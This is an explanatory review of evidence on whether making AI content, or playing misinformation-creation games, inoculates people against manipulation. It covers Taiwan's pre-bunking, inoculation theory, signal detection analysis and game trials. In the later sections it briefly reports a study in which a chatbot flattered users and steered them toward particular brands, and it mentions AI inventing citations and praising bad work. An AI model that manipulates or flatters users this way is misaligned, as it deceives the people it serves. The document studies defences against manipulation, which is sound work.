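# Does Hands-On Experience Generating AI Content Make People Resistant to AI-Enabled Manipulation?

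## The claim, and four things resistance can mean

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request, and some people use them to deceive. The best-known example is the deepfake, an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered and that passes for genuine. Other examples are invented restaurant reviews, social media accounts with no person behind them, and chatbots that argue a case to one listener at a time. Governments have responded with laws, and platforms have removed content. Another approach is to prepare people beforehand so that the deception fails. Some educators, officials and researchers think the best preparation is hands-on, and that people who have made AI content themselves are harder to manipulate with it.

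Hands-on experience here means having personally used a generative AI system to produce text, images, audio or video. Reading about such systems or looking at their output does not count. The distinction matters because much of the evidence offered for the claim concerns viewing AI content or making things without AI.

### Tang and the Taiwanese example

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has argued for something close to this in many interviews. In *Interview with Yedioth Ahronoth*, Tang recalled sitting on the committee that rewrote Taiwan's basic curriculum, which since 2019 has used the term "competence" where it used to say "literacy". Tang explained the difference on another occasion: "Literacy is when you read; competence is when you produce." A literate pupil receives information and thinks critically about it, while a competent pupil does a journalist's work, which for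 Tang includes checking sources, balancing them, and correcting presidential candidates while they debate. Tang argues that going through the process of fact-checking "inoculates the mind", whereas reading finished fact-checks does little to protect people.

In *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, Tang described filming a deepfake of Tang in 2022 with a government science and technology board, and showing the public how easily a MacBook could produce one. Tang calls this "pre-bunking", meaning that people learn about a manipulation before they meet it, and compares it to a vaccine. Tang also reports that people in Taiwan can now see through a deepfake video "at a glance", and that the deepfakes that appeared around the January 2024 presidential election had little or no effect on the outcome.

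Neither half of this quite matches the claim about hands-on experience. Pupils who check a candidate's statement produce something, but they don't need generative AI to do it. Although the 2022 video involved AI, the public only watched it.

More basically, nobody knows how the election would have gone without the preparation. There is no similar electorate that faced the same attack without pre-bunking to compare Taiwan with, and several other explanations fit the calm outcome just as well. One is that voters saw few deepfakes. Less than a month before the vote, Li's *Seeing is not believing*, written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reported that most audiovisual disinformation still consisted of doctored photographs and old videos in false contexts, with only a few probable deepfakes. Another is the way Taiwan counts votes. Tang has explained that the ballots are on paper and that influencers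 from all three parties film the tally, so when a deepfake alleging fraud appeared straight after the count, voters could turn to footage from their own side. That footage would have reassured even people who could not recognise a deepfake. *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, credits pre-bunking together with communications regulation and an effort to build trust in the media, but these measures all ran at once, so a single election cannot show how much each contributed.

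One possible explanation, Taiwan's deepfake law, looks weak. A May 2023 amendment to the election law let candidates have the police examine deepfakes of them and then demand their removal. But *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) found that in three years nobody had reported an election deepfake through that channel.

Some of Tang's other remarks fit poorly with "at a glance". Tang has described a wave of deepfake advertisements in Taiwan in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, seemed to offer investment advice. Retired engineers, schoolteachers and shopkeepers lost money to them. When such scams fell by more than 94% during 2025, Tang credited a new law and did not mention people getting better at spotting fakes. Tang has also said that hostility between supporters of different parties fell after the 2024 election, and lists pre-bunking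 first among the causes. That before-and-after comparison has the same gap, and a fall in hostility would not show that people had become better at spotting fakes.

Taiwan's local elections of November 2026 brought more reports of disinformation but no better test of the claim. 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, summarised an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter, which traced more than 500 fake videos attacking the ruling party, with tens of millions of views, to a network with links to China. Taiwan's police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation of all kinds by 16 November, according to Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*. These figures don't show how many viewers believed what they saw, or whether those who did had ever made a deepfake.

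### Inoculation theory

The idea behind Tang's vaccine goes back to inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire set out in 1961 by analogy with a weakened pathogen that prompts the body to make antibodies. Someone may firmly believe that people should brush their teeth after every meal and never have heard anyone deny it. Because they have never had to defend the belief, the first clever argument against it may weaken it considerably. Inoculation prepares them in three steps. First, they learn that the belief is open to attack, which gives them a motive to defend it. McGuire called this step threat. Second, they see a weakened example of an attack, such as a thin argument that frequent brushing wears down enamel. Third, they read a rebuttal or work one out themselves. When they meet a stronger argument later, they have a reason to resist it and some practice in doing so.

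McGuire contrasted this with a supportive defence, which only adds more reasons for the belief. Supportive defences protected people less well than refutational ones, which include the attack and its answer. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed the general effect and found that resistance extended to arguments the preparation had not mentioned.

Researchers now use inoculation against misinformation and distinguish two forms. In passive inoculation, people read or watch material that someone else has prepared. In active inoculation, they produce the arguments or manipulative content themselves, as players do in games that researchers have built for this purpose. Making AI content to see how deception works would be a form of active inoculation.

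*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) gives the fullest academic statement of the idea for AI. Komissarov, who teaches courses on working with AI, describes learners passing through three phases. At first they are impressed by the system and trust its output. Then it fails them in a way that does some harm, such as by inventing a citation or praising bad work. After that they begin to judge, task by task, what to accept and what to check. Komissarov says that instruction cannot replace the second phase, and that students who have only heard about AI's fabrications are less resistant than those who have fallen for one.

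The evidence for this is a course with 57 students and some anecdotes from it. In one, a skilled programmer let the AI design an entire application, then watched it fail silently in a live demonstration. The programmer called the experience "humiliating" and from then on designed the structure without the AI and wrote tests for the code. The story is believable, but the course had no control group, its students had chosen to study AI, and the observer knew the theory beforehand and used no validated measure. Komissarov acknowledges all of this and presents the proposal as untested.

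The argument itself also has a problem. Komissarov treats telling students about fabrications as a supportive defence in McGuire's sense, and concludes that telling must be weaker than experience. But McGuire's contrast concerns what a defence contains, not who produces it. A lecturer who shows the class a fabricated citation and then explains what is wrong with it has given them a weakened attack and a rebuttal, even though the students made neither. The old finding therefore supports including the attack, but whether people gain more by making it themselves needs its own evidence. Komissarov's programmer, besides, was a user whose tool failed, not someone who made a fake to learn how fakes work. The paper does suggest a closer test, a game in which learners deliberately construct flattering and distorting AI conversations.

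### How making AI content might protect people, or harm them

If making AI content protects people from AI-enabled manipulation, it could do so in at least three ways, each of which would produce a different result.

The most obvious route is that makers learn the telltale features of AI content. Someone who has generated two hundred portraits has seen mismatched earrings and garbled lettering in the background, and may notice them in a stranger's picture. Makers should therefore be better at recognising AI content, though perhaps only content from similar systems. In one image study, 104 adults recognised 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. A person who had learned the telltale features of an older generator's images might be no better at recognising images from a newer one.

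People may also learn how easy AI content is to make, which was the point of Tang's MacBook example. Someone who has cloned a voice in five minutes no longer treats a recording as proof, even if they can't spot the flaws in a fake. We would expect them to become more suspicious of genuine recordings as well as fakes, unless they have another way to tell the two apart.

The remaining route is learning to recognise manipulative intent. A person who has asked a chatbot for a post that will frighten parents about a vaccine has had to think about what frightens parents, and may recognise when someone else's post is designed to do the same. This route is the closest to McGuire and has little to do with AI as such, since a post written by a human can be designed the same way. If it works, people will be harder to persuade even if they never learn to tell whether a human or an AI wrote the message.

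Experience generating AI content could also do harm by giving people unearned confidence. People who generate an image already know it is fake, so they get no practice at the task they will face later, which is judging an item of unknown origin and finding out whether they were right. They may also remember the failures, such as a hand with six fingers, and conclude that AI images are easy to spot. Researchers have measured whether people who use AI overrate themselves, but the possibility alone means that feeling better prepared is not evidence of being better prepared.

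### Four outcomes

"Resistant to manipulation" can mean at least four things, and people who argue for or against hands-on experience often slide from one to another.

- **Detection** is telling AI-generated content from content that people made or a camera recorded.
- **Truth discernment** is telling true claims from false ones, whoever or whatever produced them.
- **Resistance to persuasion** is changing one's belief or behaviour less than an unprepared person does after the same attempt at influence.
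- **Calibration** is the match between how confident people are in their judgements and how often those judgements are right.

One of the most widely shared fakes before Taiwan's 2026 vote, as 洪 describes it, put the face of Puma Shen, a candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. A hypothetical voter who has spent an afternoon making face-swapped videos now recognizes the swap from a flicker along the jaw, so her detection has improved. The next day she receives a genuine photograph of a crowd with a caption that gives the wrong city and year. She looks for signs of AI, finds none, and believes the caption, so her truth discernment is unchanged. (It may even be worse if she also dismisses a correct notice about polling hours because a synthetic voice reads it out.) In the evening she discusses housing policy with a chatbot that is clearly labeled as one. There is nothing to detect,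 but she still comes away with a new opinion. When asked how many deepfakes she would catch, she says nine in ten, but the true figure is six.

Calibration can also improve when detection doesn't. Someone who takes a hard quiz on AI faces, scores no better than chance and accepts what that shows about their ability is no better at spotting fakes. But they are much better calibrated, and may now check where a picture comes from before sharing it.

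The difference between detection and truth discernment matters somewhat in practice. Li found that old-fashioned fakes outnumbered deepfakes before the 2024 vote, so a perfect detector of AI content would have missed most of the fakes.

### Skill and suspicion

Even within detection, a higher score can mislead. Suppose people see a mix of fake and genuine items and judge whether each is fake. Calling a fake item "fake" is a hit, and calling a genuine one "fake" is a false alarm. Someone who answers "fake" every time catches every fake without any skill, so the hit rate alone is very weak evidence of skill.

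Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person separates the two kinds of item, whichever answer the person favours:

d' = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The response criterion, c, is how readily the person answers "fake":

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.70) is about 0.52, Z(0.30) is about −0.52, and Z(0.85) is about 1.04. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell fake from genuine. A c of 0 means they favour neither answer, a negative c means they lean towards "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "genuine".

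A viewer who catches 70% of the fakes and wrongly flags 30% of the genuine items has a d' of about 1.05 (0.524 + 0.524) and a c of 0. A more suspicious viewer, who catches 85% of the fakes and flags 50% of the genuine items, has a d' of about 1.04 (1.04 − 0) and a c of about −0.52 (−1.04/2).

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Correct answers if half the items are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
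| Even-handed viewer | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Suspicious viewer | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% |

The suspicious viewer is no more skilled than the even-handed one, but catches more fakes and wrongly rejects more genuine videos. The number of genuine videos rejected for each extra fake caught depends on how common fakes are. Among 1,000 videos of which 20 are fake, the even-handed viewer catches 14 fakes and wrongly rejects 294 genuine videos, while the suspicious viewer catches 17 and wrongly rejects 490. If an afternoon with an image generator makes the even-handed viewer as suspicious as the other, a test that contains only fakes will show an improvement of 15 percentage points. We would expect the same result if the experience taught people how easy fakes are to make but nothing about how to recognise them. The same arithmetic applies to truth discernment, with false claims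 in place of fakes.

### How well unprepared people do

Any benefit from hands-on experience has to be measured against a low baseline. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Some studies tested more than one setting, so the review has 34 estimates of accuracy. Eight had confidence intervals entirely above the 50% expected from guessing, and one had an interval entirely below it.

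Accuracy varied by medium. All three estimates for voices were clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. In one voice study, 36 Korean listeners identified the type of voice correctly in 75.4% of trials. In one text study, 60 trainee teachers sorting school essays were right 49.9% of the time. The review has no category for video, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about deepfakes.

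People can score clearly above chance and still be poor at detection. One of the three voice studies concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify cloned voices, even though its estimate was clearly above chance. The text result probably understates people's ability, because Ramos computed the confidence intervals from the number of judges and left out how many items each one judged, and many of the text studies had fewer than ten judges. As a result, two raters who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as clearly better than chance. Neither do 63 German university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Their 57% hit rate and 36% false alarm rate give a d' of about 0.53 and a c of about 0.09, which indicates a little skill and a slight lean towards judging texts to be human. It seems fair to conclude that unprepared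 readers are poor at detecting AI text, but the review can't establish that they have no ability at all.

One result in it bears directly on the tests of hands-on experience. In a small experiment, women talked to a partner on a screen. Those whom the researchers had told that the partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. The 33-point difference accompanied a brief warning, and participants didn't have to make any AI content.

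### Assigned and pre-existing experience

The easiest way to study hands-on experience is to ask people whether they use AI tools and compare the scores of users and non-users. This can show whether users are better at detecting AI content, but not whether using the tools made them better, because people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ in other ways that affect their scores. Age is a plausible example. In the image study with 104 adults, the odds of a correct answer fell as age rose, so if the users in a sample are mostly young, they will tend to do better even if the tools have taught them nothing. Natural ability could also matter. Ramos includes a study of 250 adults in which some people were consistently better than others at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, and a general ability to recognise objects predicted better performance. People with that ability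 might well enjoy image generators, in which case their skill would have led them to use the tools.

Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, such as age and education. Unmeasured factors can hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one. The same 104-person study found no significant effect of AI-tool use after adjusting for age and the other factors in its model. This is weak evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it, because a sample of that size could miss a modest benefit, and people who take up AI tools might have started out worse at the task for reasons the model left out.

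Randomly assigning the experience avoids this problem. If a researcher randomly chooses who will make AI content, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a reliable difference at the end must come from something in the assignment. Identifying the cause depends on what the other group did. Komissarov asks for a trial with three groups, one that meets AI's failures in practice, one that only hears about them and one that gets nothing, with validated measures and a delayed follow-up. Even this trial would not isolate the effect of making content, because people who generate images also look at many images, and the exercise gives them reason to expect a test on fakes. An effect can be credited to making images only if the comparison group sees the same images, is also warned that a test may follow, and differs only in not having produced anything.

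## Games in which players write misinformation

Most experiments in which people learn about manipulation by producing it use browser games, and almost none of those games involve AI. They still test the part of the claim about hands-on experience that comes from inoculation theory, which is that people who have used a trick on others will recognise it when someone tries it on them. If that isn't true of ordinary fake news, using an image generator might still teach people to notice garbled lettering, but there would be less reason to expect it to teach them about manipulation.

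### A round of Bad News

The best-known game of this kind is Bad News, designed by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. The player takes the role of a fake news creator on a simulated social network and tries to gather as many followers as possible without losing credibility. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) lists the six techniques the player has to use: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling. Each technique earns a badge. The player wins by getting through all six with some credibility left, and loses if the credibility meter falls to zero. The score is the number of followers. The game takes about 15 minutes.

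This is active inoculation, in which people generate their own "antibodies" (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020, *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*). Players write little, though. They choose between options the designers have prepared, including several fake stories to publish, so they produce misinformation mostly by picking the story that will spread best. A shorter game, Go Viral!, works in almost the same way but takes about five minutes and covers only COVID-19 and three manipulation techniques.

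To test Bad News, researchers ask people to rate the reliability of news items before and after they play, usually on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). In 2019 Roozenbeek and van der Linden put a survey inside the game, and about 14,000 players rated the same five items twice. Three were fakes that the researchers had written to illustrate a technique, and two came from real news. Ratings of the fakes fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while ratings of the true items moved by no more than 0.04. The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it had chosen both to play and to answer the survey.

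*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a comparison group. Its 196 participants rated 18 fake headlines, played either Bad News or Tetris, and rated the headlines again. Belief in the fake headlines fell more among the Bad News players (d = 0.60), who also became more confident in their judgements. Greater confidence is good only if their judgements improved, and researchers soon disputed whether they had.

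### Spreading and fighting misinformation in Bad Vaxx

Bad Vaxx applies the same design to vaccines. The game teaches four manipulation techniques, each through a character: Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge fakes expertise, Ali Natural argues that whatever is natural is good, and Mystic Mac sees conspiracies. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested the game in three trials with a total of 2,326 Americans, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*.

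These trials are unusually useful here because the game has two versions. In the "evil" version, the player becomes the characters' apprentice and helps them spread misinformation, while in the "good" version the player tries to defeat them. The content is otherwise nearly the same. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the versions or to Tetris, then asked everyone to rate how manipulative 12 posts were. About half the posts were manipulative and the rest were neutral. Every manipulative post had a neutral counterpart on the same subject. For example, one post claimed that the government had wiped a vaccine database to hide a rise in injuries, and its counterpart announced the launch of the database.

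Pooled over the trials, the differences from Tetris (as Cohen's d) were these:

| Outcome | "Evil" version | "Good" version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating manipulative posts as manipulative | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Discernment (gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in judging manipulative posts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Preferring to share neutral over manipulative posts | 0.11 | 0.34 |
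| Naming the technique (third trial only) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

These effects are small. If there were no effect, the average player would do better than 50% of the Tetris group. With a d of 0.31, the average player did better than about 62% of that group, and with a d of 0.16, about 56%.

Of the two versions, the "evil" one is closer to making fakes to learn how fakes work, and it improved discernment about half as much as the "good" one. In two of the three trials, its effect on discernment was statistically indistinguishable from that of Tetris. The opposite result was plausible, because playing the villain might make people uneasy about what they are doing and so supply the threat that McGuire thought a defence needs. Appel and colleagues suggest that the "good" version did better because fighting misinformation is closer to what social media users actually have to do. They also say the "good"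 version may simply be clearer, since they wrote it first and produced the "evil" version by mirroring it. The difference in discernment between the versions was not significant in any single trial. These trials don't establish that playing the manipulator is worse, but they give no support to the idea that it is better.

Appel and colleagues excluded people who did not complete the game successfully, which could make both versions look more effective than they are. The game takes about 15 minutes, while the Tetris group had to play for at least seven, so the people who remained in the game groups may have been somewhat more patient or attentive than those in the Tetris group.

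### Skill or general distrust

Participants in the 2020 trial of Bad News rated three true headlines as well as the 18 fake ones, but the published paper reported only the ratings of the fakes. The omission matters because people who have just spent 15 minutes making up news may start to distrust all news, including true stories. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the data from five studies of Bad News and Go Viral! and examined the ratings of true items too.

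They went beyond comparing average ratings, because averages can mislead even when a study includes both true and fake items. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of true headlines and 56% of fake ones, which is a d' of about 1.5. After playing a game, she demands more evidence before accepting any headline, which moves her criterion by half a standard deviation, and nothing else about her changes. She now accepts 87% of the true headlines and 36% of the fake ones. Her acceptance of true headlines fell by only 8 points, compared with 20 for fake ones, because she had accepted nearly all the true ones to begin with. The gap between the two rates has grown from 39 points to 51, which looks like better discernment, but her d' is still about 1.5.

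Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which takes every point on the rating scale in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "fake". At each cut-off they calculated the share of true items and the share of fake items that a person had rated at or above it, and plotted one against the other. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) measures skill. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For distrust they used a separate index:

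B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

H is the share of true items that a person accepts, and F is the share of fake items they accept. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the person leans towards rejecting both true and fake items.

| Group | People | AUC before → after | B″D before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, online players (2019) | 13,564 | .88 → .91 | −.09 → .04 |
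| Bad News, controlled trial (2020) | 96 | .73 → .75 | .07 → .24 |
| Tetris, controlled trial (2020) | 102 | .70 → .71 | .03 → .07 |
| Go Viral!, online players (2021) | 1,771 | .89 → .90 | .03 → .13 |

In each of the three groups that played a fake news game, distrust changed more than skill. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attributed even the small gain in skill among the 2019 online players to the test items. The two true headlines were so plainly reliable that no game could have made players doubt them, while the fake ones were ambiguous. When they pooled the eight groups that had played a fake news game and the five that had not, skill rose by d = 0.17 among the players and 0.09 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distrust rose by 0.57 among the players and 0.16 among the others, a significant difference.

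The title of their paper makes a slightly stronger claim than this. The difference in skill was 0.08, and the test statistic they report implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which includes gains as large as those in Bad Vaxx. Several of the studies had only three true items, which is very few for estimating how much people trust true news.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four new replications of the 2020 trial, with 353 students in total. Each was run by a team of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada, using its own selection of 24 false and 8 true tweets. Every team found that Bad News reduced belief in false tweets, replicating the original result. But the game reduced belief in true tweets by nearly as much (d = 0.51, against 0.58 for false ones). Players even believed true tweets less when they had rated them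 as likely to be true before the game. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones, measured by AUC, did not improve, and the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

Graham and colleagues estimate that they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect if a game reduced belief in false tweets without changing belief in true ones. Three quarters of their tweets were false, and people who notice that most of what they see is false have good reason to become harder to convince. The proportion of false items does seem to affect the results. They cite an experiment by Maertens and others in which playing Bad News raised ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

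The designers' side responded with much more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which van der Linden co-wrote, reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. It estimated skill and response bias separately, as the critics had demanded, using a single statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made them more distrustful in general. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), put the gain in discernment at d = 0.20.

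The meta-analysis addresses the statistical objection well. It measures the same two quantities in far more people, so it is no longer reasonable to say that the published gains come from distrust alone. It does less to resolve doubts about the test items. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines with clearer signs of fakery than real misinformation has, pooling more of them doesn't remove it. He also notes that an independent study by Hoes and others in 2024 found more scepticism but no better discrimination. The meta-analysis still made Stafford more inclined to think that inoculation works, and the size of that shift seems about right.

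Evidence from other games is mixed too. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* reports a randomised trial in which the game, Cranky Uncle, improved vaccine attitudes, trust in institutions and discernment no more than a video about climate change did. An earlier evaluation of a version for Uganda and Kenya found modest gains, but it compared the same players before and after the game, with no control group. The two studies also tested different populations, so the missing control group may not fully explain the difference in results.

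The Bad Vaxx trials allow a rough check on the same question, because people also rated neutral posts that closely matched the manipulative ones. In the third and largest trial, players of the "good" version rated the neutral posts as slightly less manipulative than the Tetris players did (3.07 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale), which general suspicion can't explain. Players of the "evil" version rated neutral posts as slightly more manipulative than the Tetris players did in all three trials. That difference was never significant, but suspicion may account for some of their already smaller gain.

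### Whether producing beats reading

These comparisons with Tetris cannot show that writing misinformation helped, because people who played Bad News also learned what the six techniques were. They might have learned as much from a page of text.

The oldest evidence on this is discouraging for hands-on learning. In 1961, McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis had students either write a defence of common health beliefs, such as the value of toothbrushing, or read one. Reading gave better protection against the attack that followed. McGuire thought this was because people who have never had to defend a belief write poor defences when they first try. People's first attempts at propaganda could easily be poor too.

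That experiment was about writing rebuttals, whereas a modern game asks people to produce the misinformation. The modern passive method, in which people watch instead of write, usually uses a short video. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five such videos, each about one manipulation technique. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains why the technique is misleading, and gives a harmless example, in one case a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

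The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2021 trial, again led by Basol, in which people played Go Viral!, looked at infographics about COVID-19 misinformation, or played Tetris. Appel and colleagues describe the immediate effects of the game and the infographics as comparable in size. Immediately afterwards, however, the Go Viral! players also rated *true* posts as more manipulative than the other two groups did. A week later, that side effect had gone, but the players still rated fake posts as more manipulative than either of the other groups did. The benefit of the infographics had faded by then.

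There is some evidence that the game's effect lasted longer, although only the English-speaking participants were invited to the follow-up. It isn't clear that producing posts was the reason. A game with a score and a storyline differs from a set of infographics in many ways, and people may remember it better because they enjoyed it. A larger study of how long inoculation lasts found little difference between formats. Neuroscience News quoted Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the study's authors, as saying the effects were "nearly the same for videos, games, and text-based material".

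There is also evidence that people can improve by judging news and finding out whether they were right. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in China. In the first, people judged 12 news items and got immediate feedback, with an explanation of the trick behind each false one. They became better at recognising misinformation than people who did nothing, and were still better a week later. In the second, people played a fake news game over five days, which also helped. The exercise accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores and the game for about 2%. The studies used different participants and somewhat different analyses, so this is not a direct comparison, but a single session of judging with feedback was not much less effective than five days of play.

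Ma and colleagues also asked why the game worked. The improvement seemed to come from "persuasion knowledge", meaning what people know about the tactics others use to influence them, rather than from a feeling of threat. If that is right, it suggests that learning to recognise manipulative intent helps more than simply being alarmed. However, the statistics are shaky, because the abstract gives an estimate of 0.025 that falls outside its own confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.075.

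A game like Bad News may need to add feedback, since its players, like people who generate images, already know which items are fake. Roozenbeek told Graham and colleagues about an experiment by Leder and others that followed Bad News with a feedback exercise designed to discourage excessive scepticism. The combination reportedly did improve discrimination.

So far, nobody has shown that producing content works better than reading about it when time and content are equal. In the closest comparisons, immediate effects were similar or, in McGuire and Papageorgis's case, reading had the advantage. Games may still be worth having because people will play them voluntarily. Bad News reached about a million people within two years of its release, which is more than most infographics can expect to reach.

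### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

In most tests of Bad News, the fake items are both false and manipulative, and the true ones are neither. A player who has learned only to spot conspiracy talk will therefore score well at telling true items from fake ones, without having learned anything that would help her recognize a false claim in sober language.

Many inoculation researchers don't consider this a flaw, because they want people to notice manipulation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) focuses its definition of misinformation on signs of manipulation, whether or not a fact-checker has examined the claim. Its example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it implied that the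 vaccine caused the death, and there was no evidence for that at the time.

The difference between false and manipulative content matters to anyone who hopes the games will help people tell truth from falsehood. In the third Bad Vaxx trial, Appel and colleagues tested the two separately by writing true and false headlines, each in manipulative and non-manipulative forms. One false headline stated only that mRNA vaccines contain an enzyme called luciferin. Another made much the same claim but added the number 66.6 and a question about what "they" were hiding. Players named the right technique 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the group that played Tetris. Players did not improve significantly at judging which headlines were true or, overall, which were manipulative. Appel and colleagues warn that the trial may have been too small to detect such improvements, but the result is what one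 would expect from a game that teaches techniques and no facts about vaccines.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, found the same split on a larger scale. Across five studies with 7,286 participants, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true content from false only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy. This makes sense, since a report of an epidemic can be frightening or dull whether or not it is true. Emotional language is only one clue, and people who have just had a lesson about it may need a reminder to consider whether a claim is true.

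Even the ability to recognize manipulation may not carry over from a questionnaire to ordinary scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* describes experiments in which people were inoculated against emotional manipulation and then used a simulated feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was both artificial and emotionally manipulative. It made no difference when the feed contained real tweets or artificial posts that used other techniques.

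Talking with an AI system is even less like rating headlines. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them, favoured particular brands or steered them in other ways. People without any protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Briefing people about such tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce that share, but a simple warning at the moment of manipulation reduced it to 53.7%. The briefed groups had only learned about the tactics and had not practised them on anyone, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

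## Exercises that use AI-generated content

Exercises that use AI-generated content are closer to what the claim describes than games like Bad News are, but participants in nearly all of them only look at AI content or type messages to an AI system. The clearest exception, a course in which young people made deepfakes, had 16 participants and no comparison group.

### An article about sunscreen

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* seems to test this question directly. Its 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the misleading article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead (passive inoculation), another read the explanation and also did an activity (active inoculation), and a third had no preparation. The misleading article changed people's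 beliefs about nanoparticles. Both kinds of inoculation reduced this influence but didn't eliminate it, and both also lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information. Active inoculation had the larger effect on both.

Reading plus an activity therefore increased resistance to persuasion more than reading alone, and few experiments in this area measure that outcome. But the abstract describes the activity only as "an educational activity" and doesn't mention participants generating anything. The active group also received everything the passive group did plus the activity, so a second page of explanation might have helped just as much.

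The effect of the explanation alone looks fragile. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports earlier trials with 1,223 participants, in which a similar warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the influence of a misleading article. Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence. The journal version quotes the warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information as it writes. People can evidently distrust a source in general and still be influenced by its claims about a particular subject.

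Lower trust can also do harm when the information is right. Nobody in the sunscreen trial read an accurate AI-written article about nanoparticles, so we can't tell whether the prepared readers would have resisted it too. They probably would have, since the preparation discredited the source and not the claim.

### Writing headlines and arguing with a chatbot

*Can Creating Misinformation Enable its Discernment?* reports a trial in India that made the comparison missing from the sunscreen trial, though apparently without AI. Researchers assigned 646 people to write misleading headlines using common fake news tactics, to read about those tactics, or to do neither. Everyone rated true and false headlines before and after. Both the writers and the readers got better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the abstract reports no advantage for writing.

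Even that shared improvement is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers added political ideology and "dark" personality traits to their models. Random assignment should leave the groups similar in such traits, so adjusting for them shouldn't remove a solid effect. Participants in both groups also became less willing to share all headlines, including true ones.

In the writing group, people whose headlines were more creative and misleading were less inclined to share news afterwards. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of critical evaluation, but it could equally be a sign of general suspicion. People who write inventive headlines may also have been cautious about sharing from the start.

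The effect might well be smaller if this trial were repeated with an image or text generator. People who write a misleading headline themselves have to work out what makes it misleading, but a chatbot can do most of that work for them.

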